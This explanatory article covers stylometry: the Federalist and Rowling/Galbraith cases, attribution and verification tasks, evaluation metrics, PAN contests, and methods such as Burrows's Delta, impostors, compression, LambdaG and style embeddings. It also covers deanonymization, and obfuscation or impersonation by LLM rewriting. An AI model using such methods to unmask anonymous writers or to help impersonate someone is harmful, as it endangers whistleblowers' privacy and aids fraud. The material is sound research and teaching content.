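# Identifying authors by writing style, and hiding authorship with language models

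## What do stylometry and authorship obfuscation try to do?

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, usually to work out who wrote a text. There are many ways to say the same thing, and each writer develops habits in choosing among them, mostly without noticing. Patrick Juola (2013), in *Rowling and "Galbraith"*, gives the example of a salad fork, which different people describe as "on", "at" or "to" the left of the plate. A program can count such habits and compare them with those in texts whose authors are known. Authorship obfuscation changes a text to make its author harder to identify while keeping the meaning.

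Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now guess who wrote a text and can also reword a text so that the guess fails. The idea of identifying authors by measuring their style dates back at least to the mid-nineteenth century, when the logician Augustus De Morgan proposed that average word length could settle disputes over authorship. Juola notes that this method works poorly because most people are about average, and because the same person chooses different words for a letter to a cousin and an article in *Nature*.

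### Two classic cases

Stylometry's best-known early success concerns *The Federalist*, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Of the 77 essays that appeared in newspapers, historians credited 43 to Hamilton, 14 to Madison, 5 to Jay and 3 to Hamilton and Madison jointly. The other 12 were disputed between Hamilton and Madison.

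In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) studied whether Hamilton or Madison wrote the disputed Federalist essays, partly to test their statistical methods. The two men were hard to tell apart because both wrote in the same oratorical manner and their sentences averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words, so Mosteller and Wallace counted individual words. They avoided words whose rates depend on the topic, such as "war", and relied mostly on function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand. For each of 30 such words, they calculated how much likelier the count in a disputed essay would be if Hamilton had written it than if Madison had, then combined the 30 results into overall odds.

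The odds favoured Madison for all twelve essays. After being reduced to allow for various approximations, they were 80 to 1 for the weakest case, No. 55, and 800 to 1 for the next weakest. Mosteller and Wallace also tested the method on 98 papers of known authorship, and the main version of their model favoured the correct author for every one. This test slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because they had used the same papers to estimate the word rates.

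Mosteller and Wallace did not fully trust the odds either, because their model assumed that one man or the other had written each essay in his usual way. When Time magazine reported the result in 1962, it raised the possibility that Hamilton wrote the essays and Madison later edited them, striking out "upon". Mosteller and Wallace thought this unlikely, since Madison would have had to change Hamilton's text enormously to match his own habits across so many words. *The Twelve Disputed 'Federalist' Papers*, a conference paper that draws on more than 70 later statistical studies, argues that many or all of the twelve were collaborations.

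The second case is more recent, and the author confessed. In July 2013 a reporter for London's *Sunday Times*, following an anonymous tip, asked Juola whether J. K. Rowling might have written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel by the supposed newcomer Robert Galbraith. Juola cut the novel into 11 sections and compared each with one novel by Rowling and one each by Ruth Rendell, P. D. James and Val McDermid. He made the comparison with four different measures of style, each time counting how many sections most resembled each author.

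| Measure | Closest to Rowling | Closest to McDermid | Closest to James or Rendell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of word lengths | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Rates of the 100 commonest words | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Groups of four adjacent characters | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Pairs of adjacent words | 9 | 2 | 0 |

These results are less decisive than the case's reputation suggests. McDermid wins one measure and ties another, but only Rowling came first or second on all four. Juola estimated that a random author would rank in the top two of four candidates half the time, and so would pass all four tests by luck about once in 16. He acknowledged that this estimate ignores whether the tests are independent. They are very unlikely to be, since the most common words also appear in the most common word pairs and character groups, so the true chance of a lucky match is probably higher. Juola called his result "suggestive"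 at best, and acknowledged that someone might have written like Rowling "by accident or design". The newspaper took the result to Rowling's agent, and within a day Rowling confirmed that the book was hers. The analysis took about half an hour, according to Smithsonian Magazine, compared with three years for the *Federalist* study.

### The tasks

Both cases are authorship attribution, which means naming the author of a text. More exactly, they are closed-set attribution, which assumes the true author is on a list of candidates. This assumption matters because if a fifth novelist had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, Juola's program would still have ranked one of the four candidates first.

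In open-set attribution, the true author may not be on the list of candidates, so "none of these" is a possible answer. A company that compares a leaked memo with the e-mails of twenty employees faces this problem, since the leaker may be an outsider. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) explain in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* that this is harder than closed-set attribution, where the program only has to rank the candidates for one text. An open-set program also needs a cut-off below which it rejects even the best candidate, and the same cut-off has to work across text lengths, topics and genres. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) points out that most attribution research assumes a closed set although practical cases are often open, which is a reason to read high closed-set scores with some care.

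Authorship verification is the task of deciding only whether two texts, or a text and a body of known writing, have the same author. Juola describes an example in Scientific American's *How a Computer Program Helped Show J.K. Rowling write A Cuckoo's Calling*. A critic of a repressive government applied for asylum based on articles he had published anonymously online. The judge had no list of possible authors and had to decide only whether this man had written the articles. The stylistic evidence persuaded the judge that he had.

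Account linking applies verification to online identities. An analyst might ask whether the person who posts on a programming forum under one name also posts on a political forum under another. If one account carries a real name, linking the two reveals who owns the other, which researchers call deanonymization. Author profiling infers traits such as the writer's age, sex or native language, without identifying the writer. Someone who writes "lorry" instead of "truck" has probably learned British English.

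Authorship obfuscation means rewording a text so that people or programs can't identify its author by style. A whistleblower might reword a complaint, for example, so that nobody can match it to her earlier reports. Impersonation means writing or rewriting a text so that readers or programs attribute it to a chosen other person, as when a fraudster words a payment request to pass for the finance director's. Obfuscation works if a program attributes the text to the wrong person or to nobody, whereas impersonation works only if the program attributes it to the chosen person. Both fail if the text loses its meaning or reads so oddly that it draws attention, even if no program can trace it. In LLM rewriting, a language model supplies the new wording for either purpose.

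In 2013 Juola reassured whistleblowers that checking every possible author was not feasible, and that the tipster had done more than the software to expose Rowling. That reassurance depended on the software needing a shortlist of possible authors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading language models a single text and asked who wrote it, without providing candidates, writing samples or web access. The models often identified the author correctly when that person had published a lot online.

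### Human or machine, which machine, which human

Now that machines write so much, "who wrote this?" covers three different questions, and Desai and colleagues put them to their models separately.

One question is whether a human or a machine wrote the text, which AI-text detectors try to answer. In May 2026 critics accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of having used AI, and *Granta*, which had published the story, asked the chatbot Claude for its opinion. The accusation failed. Another question, known as model attribution, is which machine wrote the text. An investigator with several hundred near-identical propaganda articles may already be sure that a model wrote them and want to know whose model it was. The answer may be a laboratory, a model family or an exact version. The last question is which human wrote the text, and the candidates could include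 anyone who has ever written anything.

Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. If an employee writes a complaint and has a chatbot reword it, a detector can correctly flag the result as machine text without identifying the employee. Because the model chose the wording but the grievance is the employee's, even the question of whether the text is human or machine has no single answer. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024), a survey of the field, treats text with joint human and machine authorship as a separate problem. Desai and colleagues ask separately who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. They count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, including one set of edits that typically changed only 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels a text as AI-assisted only once the editing passes a threshold. Two studies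 can therefore classify the same document differently without either being wrong.

The terms "attack" and "defence" cause more confusion. Privacy researchers call identifying an anonymous writer an attack and rewriting the text a defence, while researchers who build detectors call the rewriting an attack. Desai and colleagues test paraphrasing "as a defense", but the organisers of detection contests say that people who do much the same to machine text are trying to break the detectors. "The attack succeeded" may therefore mean that a writer lost her anonymity or that she kept it, so readers need to check what the attacker was trying to do.

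### How studies keep score

Accuracy is the share of cases a program gets right. For attribution, accuracy means little without the number of candidates, because random guessing would get 25% right with four authors, while the same score with ten thousand would be remarkable. For detection, accuracy can hide the errors that matter most, so researchers report several other figures.

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 essays, 100 written by a machine and 900 by people, and flags 90 of the machine essays and 9 of the human ones. It classifies 981 essays correctly, so its accuracy is 98.1%. Its recall, the share of machine essays that it flags, is 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged essays that are machine-written, is 90 out of 99, or about 91%. Its false positive rate, the share of human essays that it flags, is 9 out of 900, or 1%.

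If the same detector checks 1,000 essays of which only 10 are machine-written, it catches 9 of them and wrongly flags about 10 of the 990 human ones. Recall and the false positive rate are unchanged, but precision has dropped below half, so most of the accused students are innocent. Desai and colleagues argue that where a false accusation is much worse than a missed machine text, as in grading or literary prizes, a serious detector needs a false positive rate close to zero. A detector usually produces a score, and its user chooses the threshold for flagging a text. A stricter threshold means fewer false accusations but more misses. Many studies therefore fix the false positive rate, often at 1%, and report recall at that rate.

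Studies also often report two summary figures, F1 and AUC-ROC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

None of these rewards a program for admitting that it does not know. Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, proposed a score that does, called c@1:

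c@1 = (correct + undecided × correct/total) / total

Each undecided case gets partial credit equal to the share of all cases that the program got right. Suppose that out of 100 cases a program gets 70 right and 10 wrong and leaves 20 undecided. The undecided cases add 20 × 0.70 = 14 points, so the score is (70 + 14)/100 = 0.84. If the program had flipped a coin on those 20 cases, it would have got about 10 right and scored about 0.80. Guessing would have raised its score only if it got more than 14 right. A program that leaves every case undecided scores zero because it has no correct answers, and a program that answers every case gets a score equal to its accuracy.

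### PAN

Much of the evidence on these tasks comes from PAN, a workshop series on stylometry and text forensics that runs shared tasks, competitions in which many teams work on one problem with the same data. PAN has run 82 of them since 2007, including those of 2026, according to *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026). The problems have changed with the field. Teams attributed corporate e-mails and fiction to their authors in 2011 and 2012, faced an open set of fan-fiction writers in 2019, and worked on verification from 2020 to 2022. Since 2024 the series has also run a task on telling human from machine text, called Voight-Kampff after the test for artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

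For most tasks, teams submit a working program rather than a list of answers. They build it on example data and pack it into a Docker container, which bundles the software with everything it needs to run. The organisers then run it on their own platform, TIRA, against test texts the team has not seen. This makes it hard to tune a program to the test and lets the organisers rerun old programs under the same conditions. Teams have submitted more than 1,100 programs this way since 2012. They also write papers on their methods. For the 2026 detection task, programs were due on 7 May and papers three weeks later. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) lists the measures as F1, c@1, AUC-ROC and the rates of false positives and false negatives.

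In the 2025 edition, teams at a partner workshop, ELOQUENT, supplied machine-generated texts deliberately disguised to defeat the detectors, and the detector teams did not know in advance how the texts would be disguised. The 2026 programme exempts one task, telling human from machine reasoning, from the container rule. Teams run their own systems and submit only the output, so they can use commercial models that outsiders could not put in a container.

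## How does a program infer an author from writing style?

The author a program picks depends on which writing habits it counts and how it compares the counts, so two programs that count the same words can pick different authors.

### Which habits to count

Words that reflect a text's subject can mislead a program that infers authorship. Suppose a critic's known reviews are all of action films. A program that counts all her words will associate her with "explosion" and "stuntman", so it may fail to recognize her review of a cookery book and may attribute a stranger's action film review to her. Stylometrists therefore look for writing habits that persist when the subject changes.

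The classic choice is function words, which Mosteller and Wallace used. A writer needs "the", "of" and "but" whatever the subject, so these words appear in nearly every text, often enough for a program to estimate their rates from a modest sample. In *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024) suggest that people differ in their use of these words because the brain stores any frequently used sequence as a single unit, in the kind of memory that also handles handwriting and gait. Nearly every speaker of English has "of the" as a unit, but one academic may have "it is known that" where a colleague has "it is well established that". These units come from each person's own exposure and use, so no two people have quite the same set. In a collection of chat logs, Nini and colleagues found a writer who began messages with "she didn't" and a verb of thinking. Only two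 other people in the collection used this ordinary-looking phrase, and neither began a message with it.

The linguist Jack Grieve accepts that function-word counts separate authors but disputes the reason. He compared two columnists of similar background on the same newspaper. Their function words differed, and so did their ways of arguing: one told stories about past events, while the other explained things in long noun phrases. If Grieve is right, a program measures how someone handles one kind of writing, and the profile may not carry over to another kind. In the survey *Authorship identification under domain shift*, Haining Wang (2023, revised 2026) leaves the dispute open and suggests following the same writers across genres to see which differences last.

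Character n-grams, which are runs of *n* adjacent characters, capture function words as well as features such as spelling ("organisation" or "organization"), verb endings and spacing. A program can extract them without splitting the text into words, and a typing error changes only a few of them. But they also reflect topic. Nini and colleagues give the example of "f th", which occurs in "of the" and "if that" but also in "elf theme" and "grief therapy". One remedy is to keep only some of the sequences. In an experiment described in Wang's survey, researchers sorted three-character sequences by their position in or between words. When the test articles were on new topics, the sequences from the beginnings and ends of words and around punctuation worked at least as well as the full set, with about a third fewer features.

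Punctuation depends little on subject, so a writer who is fond of semicolons uses them in a gardening column as well as in a political one. Grieve found that adding punctuation marks to a list of words raised the share of columns correctly attributed among forty columnists from 45% to 61%. But editors change punctuation too, so a program can mistake a newspaper's house style for the writer's own.

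Syntax, the way a writer builds sentences, should depend least on topic. Software labels each word's part of speech or maps each sentence's structure as a tree, and the program counts the patterns and ignores the words. Results are mixed. On poems about varied subjects, grammar models named the right poet up to 87% of the time, against 56% for a model that used words. On news articles whose authors shared topics, the two did about equally well. In a different study of newspaper writing on new topics, a grammar model was right 24% of the time, against 70% for a model that used characters. The labelling software also fails on many informal sentences.

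None of these features is entirely independent of topic. Mikros and Argiri studied Greek newspaper articles by two authors on culture and politics, and found that four of the ten function words they examined varied with topic. When they checked each measure and kept only the 22 that seemed neutral, a program's accuracy at guessing the topic fell from 79.5% to 49%, no better than chance, but its accuracy at identifying which of the two authors wrote an article fell only from 96% to 93%.

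Another approach is to hide the content before counting anything. The program POSNoise keeps function words and punctuation and replaces most other words with their part of speech. "Our meal started with a basket of freshly baked baguette and focaccia" becomes "Our NOUN started with a NOUN of ADVERB VERB NOUN and NOUN". This also removes some style, since choosing "meal" over "dinner" is also a habit. Wang's survey concludes that names of people and places are the safest words to remove.

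### Burrows's Delta

The best-known way of comparing such counts is Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows published in 2002. His version used the 150 most frequent words in a collection, according to *The Life of Lazarillo de Tormes and of His Machine Learning Adversities* (2016), a study of an anonymous Spanish novel. Researchers still use Delta, usually with the 50 to 500 most frequent words, according to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026), which applies it to the New Testament. Delta has three steps.

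The program first computes each word's relative frequency, *p*, which is its count divided by the length of the text. This puts a short letter and a long novel on the same scale.

It then converts each frequency into a z-score, which measures how unusual the frequency is in a whole collection of texts:

z = (p − μ) / σ

Here μ is the word's average frequency across the collection and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the frequency varies from text to text. A z-score of 1 means the text uses the word one standard deviation more than average. Without this step, "the", which may make up 6% of a text, would outweigh rarer words.

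Finally, the program takes the difference between the two texts' z-scores for each word, ignores the sign, and averages over all *n* words:

Δ = (|z₁ − z₁′| + |z₂ − z₂′| + … + |zₙ − zₙ′|) / n

Suppose the collection averages 60 uses of "the" per thousand words with a standard deviation of 8, and the unknown text has 64. The unknown text's z-score for "the" is (64 − 60)/8 = 0.5. If "but" averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the unknown text has 4, its z-score is −1.0. If "upon" averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the unknown text has 1.1, its z-score is 1.2. The table also includes z-scores for two candidates, A and B, calculated the same way.

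| Word | Unknown text | Author A | Author B | Gap to A | Gap to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| but | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| upon | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| **Average gap (Delta)** | | | | **0.20** | **1.63** |

A has the smaller distance, so the program names A as the author. Three words are far too few for a real case, but the arithmetic is the same with 500.

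*Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) shows that the averages cancel when one z-score is subtracted from another. This leaves (p − p′)/σ, the difference in a word's frequency divided by how much that frequency usually varies. The same difference therefore counts for more when most writers use the word at a similar rate. In the example, A and the unknown text differ by 0.8 uses of "the" per thousand words and by only 0.15 uses of "upon", yet "upon" adds three times as much to the distance. An analyst can also list each word's share of the total, which makes Delta easy to check.

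The New Testament study converts distances into probabilities by giving each candidate at distance Δ a weight of e^(−cΔ) and dividing by the sum of the weights. The result depends on c. For the same texts, author A in the example gets 81% with c = 1 and 99% with c = 3. The percentages also cover only the listed candidates, so they leave out the possibility that someone else wrote the text.

Researchers have proposed many refinements. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) leaves out pronouns and drops words that appear in too few of the texts. Pronouns can mislead in fiction because a first-person novel is full of "I" whoever wrote it. Cosine Delta compares the directions of the two lists of z-scores and ignores their magnitudes, so two texts match if they favour and avoid the same words, even if one does so more strongly. The study of the Spanish novel concluded that Burrows's original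 had repeatedly outperformed its modifications. Later comparisons favour Cosine Delta in many settings, but Pronin and Kazartsev note that no variant performs best on every language and collection.

### The impostors method

Delta ranks candidates, so it helps little when there is only one suspect. An analyst who finds a distance of 0.8 between a threatening letter and a suspect's e-mails can't tell whether that is close. The impostors method, which Koppel and Winter published in 2014, addresses this by also comparing the letter with other people's writing.

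The analyst collects texts by impostors, people who did not write the letter. The program picks a random subset of features, typically common four-character sequences, and uses only those to check whether the suspect's writing is closer to the letter than any impostor's is. It repeats this many times, with a new random subset each time. The score is the share of rounds in which the suspect comes closest, so 87 rounds out of 100 gives a score of 0.87. The program accepts the suspect as the author if the score is above a threshold.

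The random subsets guard against coincidence. An innocent suspect may share one distinctive habit with the letter's author, such as frequent dashes, but that habit helps only in rounds where the program draws it. The true author should resemble the letter in most habits and so win most rounds. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) uses a stricter variant, which picks the impostors whose writing is most like the suspect's. It scores the suspect by rank in each round, so coming second still earns partial credit. The settings were 300 features, 100 impostors and 25 rounds.

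The method depends on the impostors being a fair comparison. If the disputed text and the suspect's writing are both chat messages and the impostors are business e-mails, almost any chat writer will look like the author. Nini and colleagues report an experiment in which the method was right about chat logs 92% of the time when the impostors were also chat logs, 74% when they were blogs, and 54% when they were business e-mails or academic articles, which is hardly better than chance. Koppel and Winter found that using about 200 impostors from web searches could make up for not matching the genre, and that the method could work on texts of 500 words.

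### Compression

A program can use file compression to compare two texts without choosing features. A compressor such as PPM (prediction by partial matching) predicts each character from the ones just before it, and uses fewer bits for characters that it predicts well. If it has already processed a page by the same author, the next page takes less space because the two share many phrases and spellings.

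COAV, a verification program by Halvani and colleagues, compresses the questioned text, the known text, and the two joined together. It then computes a distance from the three sizes:

distance = 1 − (size₁ + size₂ − size of both together) / √(size₁ × size₂)

Suppose each text compresses to 4,000 bytes. If the joined file compresses to 7,400 bytes, joining the texts saved 600, and the distance is 1 − 600/4,000 = 0.85. If it compresses to 7,800, the saving is 200 and the distance is 0.95. The program concludes that the texts share an author if the distance is below a threshold, which it sets using pairs of texts with known authorship. COAV performs about as well as the impostors method, runs much faster, needs no impostors and gives the same answer every time. However, two texts about the same court case share names and legal terms, which lower the distance just as shared habits of style do,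 so researchers often mask the content first.

### The likelihood ratio

Forensic linguists increasingly report a likelihood ratio in court, as DNA analysts do, because a yes or no from any of these programs would overstate what the expert knows. The ratio is the probability of the evidence if the suspect wrote the text, divided by the probability of that evidence if somebody else did. Mosteller and Wallace used ratios of this kind to calculate their odds for Hamilton and Madison.

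The ratio takes account of both similarity and rarity. If the letter and the suspect's e-mails both contain "of the", the texts match, but so would anyone's, and the ratio stays near 1. Suppose instead that the letter's features would turn up in one in ten letters by the suspect and one in a thousand by other people. The ratio is then 100. Courts combine it with the other evidence by Bayes' theorem:

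odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the other evidence puts the odds at a thousand to one against the suspect having written the letter, a ratio of 100 changes them to ten to one against, so he probably did not write it. If the odds were even, the same ratio makes them a hundred to one in favour. Nini and colleagues stress that the expert must report only the ratio, because the starting odds are for the judge or jury to decide. Experts usually give the logarithm of the ratio, so that 0 means no evidence either way, positive numbers support the suspect's authorship and negative numbers count against it.

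Nini and colleagues propose LambdaG, a method that produces such a ratio from grammar. It replaces the content words with labels, then builds a small statistical model of the suspect's known writing, which gives the probability of each word, label or punctuation mark based on up to nine before it. It builds 100 comparison models the same way from random samples of other people's sentences. For each item in the questioned text, it divides the probability from the suspect's model by the probability from each comparison model. If the suspect's model gives a comma a probability of 0.20 at some point and a comparison model gives it 0.02, the comma is ten times as likely under the suspect's model. LambdaG averages the logarithms of these ratios for each item, then adds up the averages over the whole text. Nini and colleagues compared it with other methods on 12 collections of texts, and it was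 the most accurate on seven.

LambdaG's raw total can't yet be trusted as a ratio. The sum counts every item as new evidence, but the tenth use of a phrase is much weaker evidence than the first, so long or repetitive texts produce exaggerated totals. Nini and colleagues checked the totals with a standard error measure, on which a perfect system scores 0 and one that provides no information scores 1. The raw totals scored between 1.6 and 18.0, so taking them at face value would have been worse than having no evidence, although larger totals did tend to mean the same author.

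Calibration corrects this. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, compare it to weather forecasting: when a good forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days. To calibrate a program, the analyst runs it on many pairs of texts whose authorship is known and fits a line that converts raw scores into calibrated ones. This lowered LambdaG's log-likelihood-ratio cost to between 0.25 and 0.89. The impostors method and style embeddings need the same treatment before their scores are meaningful in court. The pairs should resemble the case, but nobody has a large collection of, for example, ransom notes with known authors. Barlow and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by scaling LambdaG's total according to the text's length or repetitiveness. The better of these two corrections beat ordinary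 calibration in about 45% of tests over 15 collections, so it did nearly as well with less data.

### Style embeddings

A person chooses which function words or character sequences a program counts. With a style embedding, a neural network instead learns from examples how to turn texts into lists of numbers, so that texts by the same author get similar lists. One widely used model is LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations), introduced by Rivera-Soto and colleagues in 2021. One version learned from more than 300 million Reddit comments by a million users. LUAR samples 32 words or word fragments from each of 16 parts of a text, processes each sample, and combines the results into 512 numbers.

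The training is contrastive, meaning that the program shows the network two texts and adjusts it to bring their lists of numbers closer together if one person wrote both, or to push them apart if two people did. Nini and colleagues used a simple form of this rule when they adapted LUAR to their own data. For two texts by the same author, the penalty is the distance between their lists, so a pair 0.5 apart has a penalty of 0.5. For two texts by different authors, the penalty is the amount by which the distance falls short of 2, so a pair 0.5 apart has a penalty of 1.5 and a pair more than 2 apart has none. Training lowers the total penalty over many pairs. The individual numbers have no meaning of their own, and only the distances between lists matter. Because the network learns to separate writers in general, an analyst can use it on people who were not in the training data.

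The network can learn topic as well as style, because the training labels record only who wrote what. If one Reddit user writes about fishing and another about chess, the network can tell them apart by "trout" and "bishop", and the training rule doesn't penalise this. Wegmann and colleagues trained a model without controlling for topic and tested it on different kinds of pairs. Its AUC-ROC was 0.79 when the pairs by different authors came from anywhere on Reddit. It fell to 0.58, little better than guessing, when both authors came from the same conversation and topic no longer helped.

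Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, tested the same worry by replacing all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, nearly half of the text, with a blank marker. They trained LUAR on what was left, then tested whether it could find other texts by the same author. It did nearly as well as when trained on full text, and in some settings better. They concluded that such embeddings mostly capture style, with a little topic mixed in. Haining Wang's survey interprets their experiments more sceptically, as evidence that the embeddings capture style "only loosely". The experiment supports the milder claim that a network can learn to identify authors mainly from grammar, but it does not show that a network with access to the nouns will ignore them.

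One fix is to choose training pairs in which topic doesn't help identify the author. According to *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for style embeddings, most of them differ mainly in how their makers choose these pairs. Wegmann and colleagues trained a second model on texts by different authors from the same conversation. When given one text with the same style and another with the same content, it chose the style match 42% of the time, compared with 24% for the model without this control. Both are below the 50% expected by chance, so both models still chose content more often than style. The topic-controlled model was also worse at finding an author's other texts, scoring about 46 out of 100 on the benchmark, compared with about 78 for LUAR. Some of that gap is presumably due to topic, which is a real clue when people keep writing about the same things.

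### What each method needs

Besides the questioned text, the methods need different things.

| Method | Writing by the suspect or candidates | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Burrows's Delta | Samples from every candidate | A collection of texts to supply averages and standard deviations |
| Impostors | Samples from the suspect | Texts by other people in the same genre, and test pairs to set a threshold |
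| Compression (COAV) | Samples from the suspect | Test pairs to set a threshold |
| LambdaG | Samples from the suspect | Sentences by other people, and test pairs for calibration |
| Style embedding | Samples from the suspect | A trained network, and test pairs to set a threshold |

All of these methods need enough text, because rates are unstable in short samples. A word that someone uses five times per thousand words should appear 2.5 times on average in a 500-word letter, so one or four uses would be unremarkable. In 5,000 words it should appear 25 times, give or take five. Maciej Eder found that frequent-word methods need about 5,000 words for novels in English and several other languages, and 2,500 for Latin prose. Embeddings can work with less text, but they also improve with more. LUAR's AUC-ROC on blogs was 0.76 with one post and 0.96 with five, according to *Theory-Grounded Evaluation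 Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026).

The samples should also match the questioned text in genre, which can matter more than topic. In one experiment, 21 students each wrote in six genres on six topics. A program attributed 94% of texts correctly when it had not seen the topic before, and 82% when it had not seen the genre. For nine authors who wrote in both classical and vernacular Chinese, programs that did well within either form fell nearly to chance when trained on one and tested on the other. LambdaG seems less affected by such mismatches, although using academic papers as the comparison for chat logs still cut its accuracy by 0.27.

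A paraphrase that keeps the meaning changes function words, punctuation and sentence structure, but most names and technical terms have to stay. Masking content helps when the topic changes, but it does little against a paraphrase, which alters the features that masking preserves. Paraphrasing also changes the rates and sequences that Delta and LambdaG measure. Compression and character n-grams can no longer rely on repeated phrases but can still match the names. Embeddings are vulnerable too, and training on more authors does not fix this. Wang and colleagues found that paraphrasing hurt LUAR's rankings more as the number of authors in its training data grew from 100,000 to five million.

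Rewording a text with a language model also makes thresholds and calibration less reliable, even when some of the author's habits survive. Analysts usually set these using pairs of ordinary human texts, which don't resemble a case where a model has reworded the questioned text. A score that would normally be strong evidence may then be much weaker evidence, or may support the wrong conclusion.

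## How reliable is stylometry on text nobody has disguised?

Published scores for stylometry on undisguised writing range from almost perfect to no better than guessing. Much of that variation comes from differences between the tests. A program that does very well on long texts of one kind can fail completely when it has to match someone's essay to their text messages.

### A hundred thousand bloggers

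Before 2012, researchers had rarely tested their programs on more than a few hundred authors. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tested a program on 100,000. They removed three posts from one blog in a large collection, then had the program rank all the blogs by how likely each blogger was to have written those posts. The program described each post with about 1,200 numbers, including rates of function words and patterns of sentence structure. They chose features with little connection to topic, and removed signatures and anything else the blogger might not have typed.

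The program's first guess was right 20% of the time, compared with 0.001% for a random guess. The right blogger was among its first 20 guesses in 35% of cases, which is useful to an investigator who can narrow a shortlist by other means. The program did better when it had more text to learn from. The average blogger had about 20 known posts, and for bloggers with 40 to 50, the first guess was right 30 to 35% of the time.

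A program that is wrong four times in five is a poor basis for accusing anyone, so Narayanan and colleagues also had it give no answer when its confidence was low. Over 80% of its remaining guesses were right, but it correctly identified only half as many authors. For every 100 anonymous bloggers, it named about 12, about 10 of them correctly.

In these tests the anonymous posts came from the same blog as the known ones, so they shared its tone and audience. The team then ran a harder test with about 2,000 pairs of blogs whose owners had listed both on a Google profile. Given one blog, the program had to find its partner among 99,999 others. Its first guess was right about 12% of the time, Narayanan reports in his blog post *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). Changing context probably reduces accuracy more than the drop from 20% suggests, because this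 time the program had a whole blog to work from instead of three posts. When it could decline to answer, a little over half of its guesses were right, so for every 100 bloggers it identified about six correctly and nearly as many wrongly.

### PAN's verification contests, 2020 to 2023

PAN's 2020 and 2021 verification contests used pairs of texts from fan fiction, amateur stories set in the world of an existing work. A typical problem was to match a Harry Potter story to a Sherlock Holmes story by the same person. The excerpts were long, about 21,000 characters each.

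| Year | Texts in each pair | Leading AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Two fan-fiction stories | 0.969 |
| 2021 | Two fan-fiction stories by authors new to the programs | 0.972 (one of the top three teams) |
| 2022 | Two different types out of essays, e-mails, text messages and business memos | 0.598 |
| 2023 | Two different types out of essays, e-mails, interviews and transcribed speech | 0.616 |

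In 2020 every author in the test also appeared in the training data, though with different stories. Kestemont, Manjavacas and colleagues (2020) report in *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2020* that the winner's overall score, an average of several measures, was 0.935. They also estimated how similar in topic the two stories in each pair were, to check how far the programs had relied on subject matter. The programs were more likely to answer "same author" when the topics were close, and the different-author pairs they got wrong were more alike in topic than those they got right. Another team's program scored 0.963 on training data the team had set aside, but 0.685 on the official test, below a simple baseline that compared groups of four characters.

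The 2021 test used only authors and fictional worlds that were absent from the training data, which should have made it harder, but scores stayed high. *Feature Vector Difference based Authorship* (Weerasinghe, Singh and Greenstadt, 2021) reports an AUC-ROC of 0.972, and the three best teams all had overall scores above 0.93. Either fan-fiction writers keep their habits from one fictional world to the next, or something else in the data was helping. When other researchers rebuilt the 2021 test with a different division of the data, the unseen authors were harder.

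For its 2022 contest, PAN switched to writing by 112 native English speakers aged 18 to 22, and the two texts in a pair were always of different types, such as an essay and an e-mail. Stamatatos, Kestemont and colleagues ran the three best programs of 2021 on the new pairs (*Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2022*, 2022). The programs' overall scores fell from above 0.93 to between 0.31 and 0.36, and their AUC-ROC fell to between 0.49 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The 2021 winner answered "different authors" for 10,370 of the 10,478 pairs, though half of all the pairs shared an author.

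Programs built for the 2022 contest did little better. The highest overall score, 0.600, went to the organisers' own character-counting baseline, which answered "same author" for 9,199 pairs and "different authors" for only 17. Always answering "same author" gives an F1 of 0.667 when half the pairs match, and the baseline's F1 was 0.669. Its AUC-ROC, which can't be raised by always giving the same answer, was 0.546. The organisers took the baseline's top score as a sign that traditional methods may still beat neural networks on hard cases, but that reading overstates how well the baseline did.

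The fall between 2021 and 2022 can't be attributed to genre alone, because PAN also changed several other things. The new texts were shorter, down to about 600 characters for the text messages. The training set shrank from more than 275,000 pairs of fan fiction to about 12,000 pairs of the new texts. The organisers also replaced names and places with neutral tags, which removed clues to topic. Length can't be the whole explanation. The essays averaged 10,000 characters and the e-mails more than 2,000, and no program reached an AUC-ROC of 0.6 on those pairs either.

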